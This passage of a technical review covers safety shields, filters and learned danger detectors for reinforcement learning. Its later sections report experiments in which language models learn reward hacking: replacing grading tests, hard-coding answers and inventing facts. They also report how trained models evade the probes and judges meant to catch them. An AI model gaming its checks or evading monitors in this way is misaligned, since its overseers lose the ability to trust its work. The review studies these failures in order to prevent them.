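The final test used a real robot hand with 16 joints to handle a screwdriver in three tasks. In the first, the hand had to keep rotating the screwdriver without dropping it. In the other two, it had to turn the screwdriver from horizontal to vertical and hold it for at least five seconds, with the palm facing down in one task and up in the other. Both the original policies and GUARD's Q-functions had been trained entirely in simulation. Each method had 20 trials per task.

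| Task | Success without GUARD | Success with GUARD | Drops without GUARD | Drops with GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 20% | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Reorientation, palm down | 70% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| Reorientation, palm up | 30% | 10% | 5% | 20% |

With so few trials, only the improvement in rotation is clearly larger than chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p-values of about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.24 for the three success rates. The fall in the palm-up task, from six successes to two, could therefore be due to chance.

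Gupta and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a real failure and attribute it to the simulator's inaccurate contact model. On the real hand, the screwdriver often rotated sharply partway through the movement. The same policy rarely caused this in simulation, so the Q-function was trained on very few examples of it. They suggest that the Q-function therefore could not predict the rotation and did not provide the needed correction.

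This explains why GUARD failed to help, but not fully why it might do harm. One possible reason is that GUARD keeps pushing the actions even where the Q-functions are wrong. Disagreement among the five Q-functions is meant to protect against such errors, but all five learned from the same simulated data and could share a mistake. Gupta and colleagues plan to vary the simulation more widely and add data from real robots. For the palm-up task, the real-robot data would have to include the sharp rotations that the simulator missed.

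## Blocking actions with a learned shield

A policy trained with penalties and constraints can still choose a dangerous action. A shield can block that action before it takes effect. Its check does not depend on how the policy was trained, so engineers can also use a shield with a controller someone else built.

### One step of a shield

The car that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose it is 26 metres away and its controller acts ten times per second. One step of a shield then works as follows:

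1. The policy proposes an action, here to keep the current speed.
2. A model predicts the next state. After a tenth of a second, the gap will be 24 metres.
3. The shield scores that state. Here the score is the gap minus the stopping distance, so it is 24 − 25 = −1.
4. The shield compares the score with a threshold, here 0.
5. The score is too low, so the shield discards the proposal and applies a fallback action, here full braking.

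In symbols, with s′ for the predicted state, V for the score and δ for the threshold, the executed action is

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{policy}} & \text{if } V(s') > \delta \\ a_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After a tenth of a second of braking, the gap is about 24 metres and the stopping distance is about 23 metres, so the car can still stop. A shield that checked only whether the next state was a crash would accept full speed until the last two metres. The score therefore has to measure whether the fallback can still prevent a later failure.

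### Shields from a formal model

The strictest shields come with a proof of safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that compute such a shield from a model of the environment and a formal definition of the unsafe states. The computation works backwards from the set of unsafe states. It repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the system into the set, whatever the agent does, until there are none left to add. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the system outside the set. If the model is correct, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even during training.

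Such a shield treats a freak gust of wind like an everyday event, which can rule out every useful action. A probabilistic shield instead accepts an action if the chance of failure within a fixed number of steps is at most ε, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. This limit applies to each step separately, so the total risk can exceed ε. If ε is 10% and a risky action has a 10% chance of causing a crash each time, the shield can accept that action four times in a row, for a total risk of 34%.

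Koenighofer and colleagues show the effect of ε with a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With ε at 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings but stayed further from the walls than a drone trained without a shield. It also learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or with ε = 0.

The main difficulty is getting the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates one automatically, but it does so for small grid worlds whose rules are already in the simulator's code. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses an approximate model learned during training. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a shield correct in advance but estimate some of its parameters while the system runs. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can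 keep a system out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle. Learned shields are meant for systems that nobody can model this way. They replace the model, the score or the fallback with something trained on data, and they usually no longer come with a proof of correctness.

### Correcting an action as little as possible

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, assume that sensors already measure the dangerous quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. Only the effect of an action on this quantity c is unknown. A network g learns it from records of single steps, using the approximation

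$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

If the predicted value exceeds the limit C, their safety layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back to the limit:

$$a^{*} = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a - C}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\Big)$$

Suppose the factory machine is at 69 °C, the limit is 70 °C, and each unit of heating power adds 0.5 °C. The policy proposes 4 units, which would heat the machine to 71 °C, 1 °C over the limit. Then λ is 1/0.5² = 4, and the correction is 4 × 0.5 = 2 units. The machine receives the remaining 2 units and reaches 70 °C. The formula assumes that at most one limit constrains the action at a time and that some permitted action satisfies it.

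Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. They ran training ten times per task and saw no violations. They also tried a reward penalty near the boundaries, but all six widths they tested for the penalty zone led to many violations. In the two spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

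These results depend on a safety margin, because the layer looks only one step ahead and a moving object can't stop at once. The ball's limit was a tenth of the way in from each wall. The car in the earlier example would need a margin of 25 metres. The count of zero also leaves out the 1,000 episodes of random actions used for training, some of which may have ended at a boundary. As with the learned costs discussed earlier, accuracy on the training data was a poor guide to safety in use. When Dalal and colleagues kept one random action for a whole episode, the network predicted the data more accurately but the safety layer worked less well.

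A camera image contains no single number that has to stay below a limit. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, therefore learn a function B that is positive in states like those in safe demonstrations and negative elsewhere. Their filter chooses the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

$$\dot B + k B \ge 0$$

where Ḃ is the rate of change of B and k is a positive constant. (The paper allows a more general form of the second term.) The condition lets B fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so in theory B never becomes negative.

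The demonstrations contain no unsafe states, so Castañeda and colleagues generate substitutes. They train a network to imitate the demonstrator, pick actions to which this network assigns a very low probability, and use a learned model to predict the state each action would lead to after one step. They then treat these predicted states as unsafe during training.

In a simulated room with an obstacle, the filter reduced the time a robot spent in collision or outside the room from 47% to 0.3%. In a simulated corridor, it reduced a car's time in collision from 81% to 1.6%. The unfiltered controllers were deliberately naive (the car's drove straight ahead and hit the wall at the first corner), so the comparison with other filters is more informative. A filter that rejected actions the demonstrator was unlikely to take reduced these times only to 2.5% for the robot and 8.8% for the car at its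 strictest setting, and it changed the controllers' actions more. A filter based on ensemble disagreement barely helped.

Castañeda and colleagues warn that training enforces the conditions on B only at sampled points, so the system is not guaranteed to stay in familiar states. Like anomaly penalties, the filter can also discourage emergency stops if no demonstrator made one.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

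A small correction is not always enough. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a second policy takes over completely when the estimated risk of an action passes a threshold. The estimate comes from a risk critic like the ones in the previous section, and this recovery policy is trained only to lower it. The task policy, which proposes the actions, never has to balance reward against safety.

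The critic first learns from recorded failures. In a task where a simulated robot had to pull out one block without toppling the others, the records contained 20,000 steps, 363 of them with a violation. Performance was still good with 1,000 steps. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected examples by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle, which is feasible in a simulator but not with a real car.

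Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by their ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and about 3 times as high on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. This ratio can become large when violations are rare, but in the block task the better version of Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

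Thananjeyan and colleagues divide the remaining violations into those where the critic missed the hazard and those where the recovery policy failed after taking over. In 95% to 98% of violations in the block task, the recovery policy was already in control when the robot toppled a block. With a moving arm added as an obstacle, the share was 27% to 55%. On the real robot it was 0%, so the critic missed the hazard in every violation. The analysis counts a late alarm as a failure of the recovery policy, so the critic may be partly responsible for the violations in the block task. A better critic would help the real robot most, while the block task probably needs earlier warnings or a better recovery policy. The researchers suggest calling a human when recovery is hard to learn.

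### Learning the boundary from early failures

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADVICE, a method that starts without any records. ADVICE lets the agent train without a shield for 1,000 episodes. It then labels a state-action pair unsafe if the pair led directly to a failure, and safe if it was the first of an episode or led directly to the goal. It discards all other pairs.

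A contrastive autoencoder then learns to compress each pair into a code h. Besides the usual reconstruction error, training minimises the following term for every two labelled pairs i and j:

$$y\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 + (1-y)\,\max\big(0,\; m - \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2\big)$$

Here y is 1 if the two have the same label and 0 otherwise. The term pulls codes with the same label together and pushes codes with different labels apart until their squared distance reaches m. To check a new action, ADVICE finds the five nearest codes and accepts the action if at least K of them are safe, where K starts at 4. If it rejects the action, it searches a grid of alternatives for those that pass and picks the one with the highest expected reward.

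In simulated navigation tasks, ADVICE had about half as many safety violations as the leading alternatives. Bethell and colleagues report that it eventually had fewer violations than a Lagrangian method that was active from the first episode. The ADVICE agent took longer routes around obstacles and earned less reward per episode, but the reward gap nearly closed when episodes were twice as long.

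ADVICE also adjusts K between 3 and 5, with a higher K making the shield stricter. It raises K when the failure rate over the last 3 episodes is more than one standard deviation above the rate μ over the last 25, and lowers K when it is more than one standard deviation below. This rule almost never relaxes the shield, although Bethell and colleagues describe it as giving a safe agent more freedom. The standard deviation is √(μ(1−μ)), which is larger than μ whenever μ is below one half. A failure rate can't be negative, so K can fall only if more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in failure. A single failure after a long safe period is enough to raise K to its maximum.

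### What a policy learns behind a shield

A shield active during training prevents accidents that the agent would otherwise have to experience, and it can speed up learning. Koenighofer and colleagues had a simulated drone deliver packages while a second drone tried to collide with it. The shielded agent never had a collision and learned in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, though the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about the same reward.

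But a shielded policy may never learn to avoid danger by itself. Suppose that whenever the policy proposes the hot mode, the factory's shield runs the ordinary mode instead, so the machine earns 1 per step. The training algorithm must credit this reward to one of the two actions. If it credits the proposed action, the hot mode appears to earn 1, the same as the ordinary mode, and the policy has no reason to stop proposing it. If it credits the executed action, the policy learns nothing about the hot mode and may also keep proposing it. Either way, the machine could run hot as soon as someone switches the shield off.

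The sources disagree about whether to credit the reward to the proposed action or the executed one. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend the executed action, because otherwise the algorithm associates the reward with an action that never happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues credit the proposed action, and Recovery RL rarely completed its task when they didn't. The recovery policy's actions can be very different from the proposals, so the task policy has to learn which of its proposals lead to a takeover. In both cases, a small penalty for each intervention would reduce the policy's reliance on the shield, and Koenighofer and colleagues mention that a shield can add such penalties for risky actions.

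A policy does not inevitably come to rely on its shield. In videos that Dalal and colleagues recorded of a spaceship during training, the safety layer corrected the ship less and less often as the policy learned to steer away from the walls. But this is a single task, and the shield stayed on throughout.

Changing the shield during training causes a further problem, because the task policy then has to learn in an environment that keeps changing. Recovery RL and ADVICE both change their shields this way. Koenighofer and colleagues note that if the corrections are fixed, the agent and the shield still form an ordinary decision problem, and the usual convergence proofs apply.

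### Treating the unknown as a failure

Shields for robots with cameras often rely on a world model, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how this state changes after each action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* how such a model can mislead a shield. They trained one on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into the area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A shield that used this prediction would accept the action.

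Their method, UNISafe, treats unreliable predictions as failures. A set of K networks predicts the next latent state, each as a probability distribution p_k. The uncertainty is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the outcome is noisy but all the networks predict the same noise, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each network is confident but they disagree, u is large. UNISafe combines u with a classifier ℓ, trained on labelled failures, that is negative in known failure states:

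$$m = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}$$

Here z is the latent state, κ is a scaling constant and ε is the uncertainty threshold, which Seo and colleagues set by conformal calibration on held-out runs. The margin m is negative if the state is a known failure or the prediction is too uncertain. A safety value function V then extends this margin into the future:

$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\, m_t + \gamma \min\Big\{m_t,\; \max_{a} V(z_{t+1})\Big\}$$

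With γ close to 1, V is roughly the worst future margin if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. Kang and colleagues' forecast of unfamiliarity has the same structure but leaves out the known failures. UNISafe accepts an action if V in the predicted state is above a small positive threshold, and otherwise applies the action with the highest V.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, some of which failed. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

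| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, noise not separated out | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The third row gives direct evidence on detectors trained without failures. This method's world model and filter learned only from successful runs, and any unfamiliar prediction counted as a failure. It prevented about a third of the failures, at least as many as the filter that had failure labels but ignored uncertainty, though the gap of two percentage points between them is within chance. UNISafe, which used both failure labels and uncertainty, prevented about half.

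UNISafe had 8 points fewer failures than the success-only filter but 7 points more unfinished runs, so it completed the task only one point more often. The failure examples were therefore valuable mainly where a toppled block does harm. A stricter threshold might also have given the success-only filter fewer failures and more unfinished runs, but the table includes only one setting for it.

The method in the last row used plain disagreement between the networks' average predictions, which does not separate unfamiliar situations from noisy ones. It had the fewest failures, partly because the robot often did nothing useful before time ran out.

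Success-only data worked much better in a simpler test with the simulated car, where the researchers could calculate the correct answer. The training data contained 1,000 safe drives. The next table shows how accurately the value function classified states, and what happened when the researchers moved the threshold away from its calibrated value.

| Threshold ε | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Balanced accuracy |
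|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% | 71% |
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% | 90% |

A threshold that was too low wrongly excluded some safe states, but one that was too high missed more than half of the unsafe ones. When Seo and colleagues replaced the disagreement score with the density of the predicted state alone, the filter detected only 56% of unsafe states. The world model tends to predict familiar-looking states even in unfamiliar situations, so the score also has to depend on the action and the transition.

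Another test of UNISafe used a real robot arm that removed blocks from a Jenga tower. Of the 720 runs in the training data, 90 were failures. In replays of 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures only.

### Why filters refuse safe actions

UNISafe replaced 38% of the actions in the block task, and some of those were presumably safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) examines why filters block safe actions. If a world model's encoder gives a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state, a filter that uses only this state can't block an action in the dangerous situation without also blocking it in the safe one.

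Mootz and colleagues measure the overlap between safe and dangerous cases by dividing recorded latent states and actions into cells of similar cases. If a cell contains nine safe cases and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to block the dangerous one. The overlap is the share of all safe cases that lie in such mixed cells. They prove that a filter of this kind must refuse at least this share of safe cases if it accepts none of the recorded dangerous ones. The filters they tested can distinguish cases within a cell, so they can refuse a smaller share.

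Their test used a simulated ball in a maze with one extra block in a random place, visible only in the camera image. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked. They compared filters that used the latent state of an ordinary world model, of a world model also trained to predict the safety labels, and of a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

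| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of its runs ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced this to 7%. The other two filters reduced it further, to 4% and 1%, mainly because they often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

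To check the explanation, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the separate encoder distinguished the two scenes in 86% of pairs, while the filter on the ordinary world model never did. The ordinary encoder had learned only to predict its own future outputs and the actions between them, which it could apparently do without representing the block.

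All three filters missed about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but the fourth column shows that the first missed 15% of the dangers that the block caused. Most dangers came from the walls, so these misses barely raised the filter's overall miss rate.

The quality of the trained classifier evidently matters as well as overlap. A filter given the exact positions of the ball and the block from the simulator had all the relevant information, yet it blocked 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The results also come from only one maze and one world model. The best design needs labelled dangerous actions to train its encoder, which an engineer with only normal-operation data does not have.

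### What a guarantee requires

Mootz and colleagues also set out when a learned filter can guarantee safety. Their threshold comes from dangerous examples, so conformal calibration here limits missed hazards instead of false alarms. A 2% limit needs at least 49 such examples. The filter then lets the system leave the set of recoverable states with a probability of at most 2% at each step, provided that

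- the system starts in a state from which the fallback can still prevent a failure;
- the fallback always ends in a safe condition that it can maintain indefinitely, such as a ball at rest;
- the dangerous actions in the calibration data resemble those that the policy will propose;
- nobody changes the encoder or the score after seeing the calibration data.

The third condition is hard to meet. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left the extension to a planner's proposals, which are far from random, for future work. The limit also applies to each dangerous proposal separately. If a policy makes 20 dangerous proposals in a run and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through can be as high as 33%.

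In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee over a whole plan. They calibrate both the world model's prediction errors and the classifier that recognises forbidden states. For the prediction errors, they divide the permitted failure probability by the number of planned steps. A 5% limit over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step, which takes at least 399 held-out transitions to calibrate. This guarantee, too, assumes that errors during operation resemble those in the calibration data. UNISafe's calibration gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only how often familiar predictions count as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues state that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

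Even a well-calibrated shield needs a fallback for when it rejects every available action. ADVICE executes the original action when none of the alternatives passes its check, so it gives no protection in the situations it rates as most dangerous. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined response such as braking or landing, or else the least dangerous action available. Even a fallback may not be enough, as in the tokamak run where the heating was already at its minimum when the warning came.

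## What happens when a policy is trained against its detector

Engineers usually test a detector on recorded data before they use it. Once the detector's score is part of the reward or a constraint, training favours behaviour that earns a high reward and a low score. Some of this behaviour is safe, and some is dangerous but missed by the detector. A trained policy can therefore trigger the detector's errors far more often than a test on recorded data would suggest.

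### Three dangerous shortcuts

Suppose the factory's controller has a safe action that earns 1 per step and three dangerous shortcuts, A, B and C, that earn 3 each. The detector always flags A and B, never flags C and raises no false alarms. In the factory's records, the safe action makes up 97% of steps and each shortcut 1%. The detector therefore classifies 99% of these steps correctly and catches two-thirds of the dangerous ones.

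The designer now subtracts 4 from the reward for every flag. A and B then earn −1, the safe action earns 1 and C still earns 3, so the best policy uses C at every step. The detector's accuracy on this policy's steps is zero. A larger penalty would not change the best policy, because the detector never flags C.

If q(a) is the probability that the detector flags action a, training looks for the action with the highest

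$$r(a) - \lambda\, q(a)$$

A test before training measures the average of q over the dangerous actions in the records, but the outcome of training depends on the highest-reward dangerous action with a low q, however rare it was in the records. The bound on learned costs has the same weakness, because it depends on errors in the states the new policy visits.

Training can also reduce a detector's accuracy by changing the data it receives. A new policy may take the machine into states that are missing from the records, where the detector's output is largely guesswork. Here the policy causes the change, whereas a worn sensor or a new product can make a detector wrong even if the policy stays the same.

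### Why random errors are harder to exploit

Suppose a second detector also misses a third of dangerous steps, but at random, regardless of which shortcut the policy takes. The average penalty for each shortcut is then 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67.

| Action | Reward | Average after penalty, if the detector always misses C | Average after penalty, if it misses a third at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
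| A | 3 | −1 | 0.33 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 0.33 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |

Both detectors catch two-thirds of the dangerous steps in the records, but only the second makes the safe action the best choice. As long as dangerous actions raise more flags than safe ones, a designer can compensate for random errors by raising λ above its break-even value, but no value of λ can compensate for a shortcut that the detector never flags.

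*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, makes the same distinction between random and systematic errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. Systematic errors also depend on some other property of the answer, which a policy can learn to produce or avoid. Most learned detectors make systematic errors, since a fixed network gives the same input the same score every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that systematic errors can delay training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on their type, so the overall error rate is not enough to predict the result.

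The direction of a detector's errors also matters. In robot experiments, *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) found that mistakenly rewarding failures harmed learning much more than withholding some deserved rewards. For a danger detector, missing a hazard is equivalent to rewarding a failure.

### Early evidence from control tasks

Roboticists met this problem when they replaced hand-written rewards with image classifiers that detect whether a task has succeeded. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can reach states that differ from the classifier's training data and that the classifier mislabels as successes.

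In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied flawed rewards in four simulated environments. In one, a self-driving car had to merge onto a busy road. The real aim was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed. Policies with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road so that the many cars on the main road never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also the average commute, because the stopped car never arrived. A flawed reward that works for a simple controller can therefore fail for a more capable one.

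Pan and colleagues proposed treating such policies as anomalies. Their detectors run the suspect policy and compare its action probabilities in each state with those of a trusted policy that people have checked. Across five traffic and epidemic tasks, the AUC of three such detectors ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, and each fell below 0.6 on at least one task. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so these figures are rough. Pan and colleagues suggested adding a detector to the training objective, but warned that it would have to withstand a policy that optimises against it.

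### Ten runs against each detector

The most detailed test of this warning comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. In the coding task, the model could replace the tests that graded its program. In the medical task, it earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the biography task, the reward gave too much weight to detail, so the model could earn more by inventing facts.

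Each experiment ran with ten random seeds, and the experiments used two kinds of detector. One was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the answer and scores it for cheating. In the coding task, a flagged answer lost 3 points, the same number a correct program earned.

In the coding task, most runs trained with these simple penalties still learned to cheat. Models trained against the judge ended only slightly better at solving problems than before training, and those trained against the probe ended slightly worse. On recorded answers, the judge had been right 86% of the time and the probe 76%.

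Wong and colleagues also built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed the real ones at both preventing cheating and improving the model's programming.

The rewards explain why the 90% detector worked. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for code that runs, but a 90% chance of losing 3 points reduced the average to 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and averaged more, about 1.25 points after occasional false alarms. By the same calculation, cheating would still be the better strategy against the 70% detector, averaging 1.4 points compared with 0.65 for honest attempts. The 70% detector did at least as well as the real ones, which mainly shows how weak the real ones were.

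The models learned to avoid detection. At first they benefited from the probe's existing errors, and later training produced new ones. In three runs against the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

A detector can deteriorate even when the model never cheats. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to cheat, so every flag was a false alarm. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on recorded cheating after this training, it caught only 48% of cases, down from 89%. This decline wasn't visible in the model's answers, and the flags almost disappeared over the run, which looked like an improvement.

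### Changes that reduced the cheating

Some changes to the detector, the penalty and the training problems helped. With a more capable judge, GLM 5.1, the trained model solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% with the original judge. The two judges had almost the same accuracy on recorded answers (85% and 86%), so the test before training could not have identified the better one. Reasoning before scoring improved the original judge but made GLM 5.1 worse.

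Easier training problems also reduced cheating. Without any detector, all ten runs on the hard problems cheated, but only 60% of runs on the easy ones did. Training twice as long on the easy problems hardly changed that rate. Cheating earns 3 points more than a failed honest attempt but no more than a successful one, so a model that can already solve the problem gains less by cheating.

Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better, while light or rare ones had no effect. But when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, the policy collapsed in 40% of runs, giving useless answers that avoided the penalty. This resembles the factory policy that switches the machine off to avoid false alarms.

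Screening drops flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them. With probes, it prevented the new errors that penalties had produced, but the models could still exploit existing ones. With judges, it did not help. Even with perfect labels, screening failed in four of ten runs. It removed every successful cheat, but it kept failed attempts at cheating and correct programs that also replaced the tests, and did not penalise either.

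Wong and colleagues combined several of these changes in the other two tasks. They made the detectors more sensitive, chose easier problems, and used a stronger judge or, for the probe, screening. The table shows how much the cheating rate fell compared with training without a detector.

| Task | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 22.4 points | 23.2 points |
| Biographies | 9 points | 86.2 points |

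In the medical task, both results match a model trained without the flaw in its reward. The probe's weak result on biographies illustrates how training changes the data. The probe had caught 68% of cheating in earlier data but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance, and that better detectors do not replace careful task design.

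### A penalty that held up

Other experiments show that a penalty can work well. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the internal activations of Qwen3-8B, a larger model in the same family. They then penalised the model for coding shortcuts such as hard-coding the expected answers. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. With a penalty of 2 or 10 times the reward for passing, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

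How much the detector reduced cheating depended heavily on the size of the penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, about 30% of passing solutions were still cheats, and with 0.5 the share was 81%, no better than without a detector. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so a weight of 1 only lowers a detected cheat's reward to that of an honest failure. Wong and colleagues' usual penalty had the same limitation, since it left a detected cheat with 0.5 points, the same as a failed honest program.

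The two results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Jiang and colleagues used heavier penalties and trained their detector on over 130,000 labelled runs of the same model at the same kind of task. The probe in the other experiments learned from unrelated examples. Most of Jiang and colleagues' training runs were also shorter (120 updates instead of 400), although the strongest penalties still worked in runs that continued to 360. The prompts explicitly permitted shortcuts, which were rare without this permission, so the cheating rates do not indicate how often such a model would cheat in ordinary use.

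In the same experiments, the penalty failed when Jiang and colleagues based it on a simple text classifier. Within 240 updates, the classifier's AUC on the policy's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, meaning it usually ranked cheats as more honest than honest solutions. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. The activation detector, which was not used in this training, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

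### Retraining the detector on the policy's behaviour

If training moves the policy towards the detector's errors, one remedy is to correct those errors as they appear. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, tested this on simulated robots that had to reach a goal or push an object without hitting obstacles. They trained a cost model on labelled runs and then used it in Lagrangian training, either keeping it fixed or regularly updating it with new labels for runs of the current policy.

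| Cost used in training | True cost, goal task (limit 20) | True cost, pushing task (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, fixed | 22.7 | 37.5 |
| Learned, updated | 18.5 | 34.9 |
| True cost | 20.7 | 36.2 |

Updating the model brought both policies within the limit but reduced reward by 6% in the goal task and 15% in the pushing task. Policies trained on the true cost also slightly exceeded the limit in both tasks, so the fixed model's errors account for only part of the excess. In the pushing task, the differences are small compared with the variation between the five training runs.

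The main burden is labelling, because someone has to judge new runs throughout training. Li and colleagues assume that these judgements contain no mistakes. The policy also has to carry out the dangerous behaviour before anyone can label it, so on a real machine each correction could require an accident.

In robotics, classifiers that recognise success can be retrained with little human labelling. In the 2019 work, a person labels a modest number of the states that the policy reaches. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, describes a method that needs no new human labels. After each round, it adds every state the policy has visited to the classifier's training data as a failure. Some of these states are real successes, so the training data must also keep the original examples of success to balance them.

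*PAKT* (2026) instead prepares its classifier in advance and then keeps it fixed. An operator records about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure, including near misses such as a memory module that is not fully inserted. This preparation can remove the errors an engineer anticipates, but the policy may still learn to exploit others.

### Ensembles and independent checks

Using several detectors removes some errors without new labels. If three detectors each miss a different one of the factory's three shortcuts, two still flag each shortcut, and a large enough penalty on the average of the flags makes the safe action best. Averaging doesn't help with shortcut C if all three detectors miss it.

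More generally, write the error of detector i as b + e_i, where b is the part that all n detectors share and e_i is its own. The average has an error of

$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

As n grows, the second term shrinks if the individual errors are independent and average zero, but the first term does not. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that disagreement between the members reflects only their individual errors, so complete agreement is no evidence that b is small. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy which that bias favours.

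Experiments with language models are consistent with this analysis. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members had similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. For a plant, this suggests that five networks trained on the same logs give less protection than a few detectors that use different sensors or methods.

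An engineer can also keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the result. When the text classifier failed, for example, the activation detector still caught nearly all the cheats. But the three outside judges that Wong and colleagues tested lost much of their accuracy, even though no model had trained against them. The checking detector should therefore work differently from the one used in training, and preferably measure the true outcome.

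Repeated use also weakens the check, because an engineer who retrains until a policy passes selects for the checking detector's errors too. Suppose nine in ten training runs produce a dangerous policy, and the checking detector passes every safe policy and a tenth of the dangerous ones. If the engineer keeps retraining until a policy passes, that policy has a 47% chance of being dangerous.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

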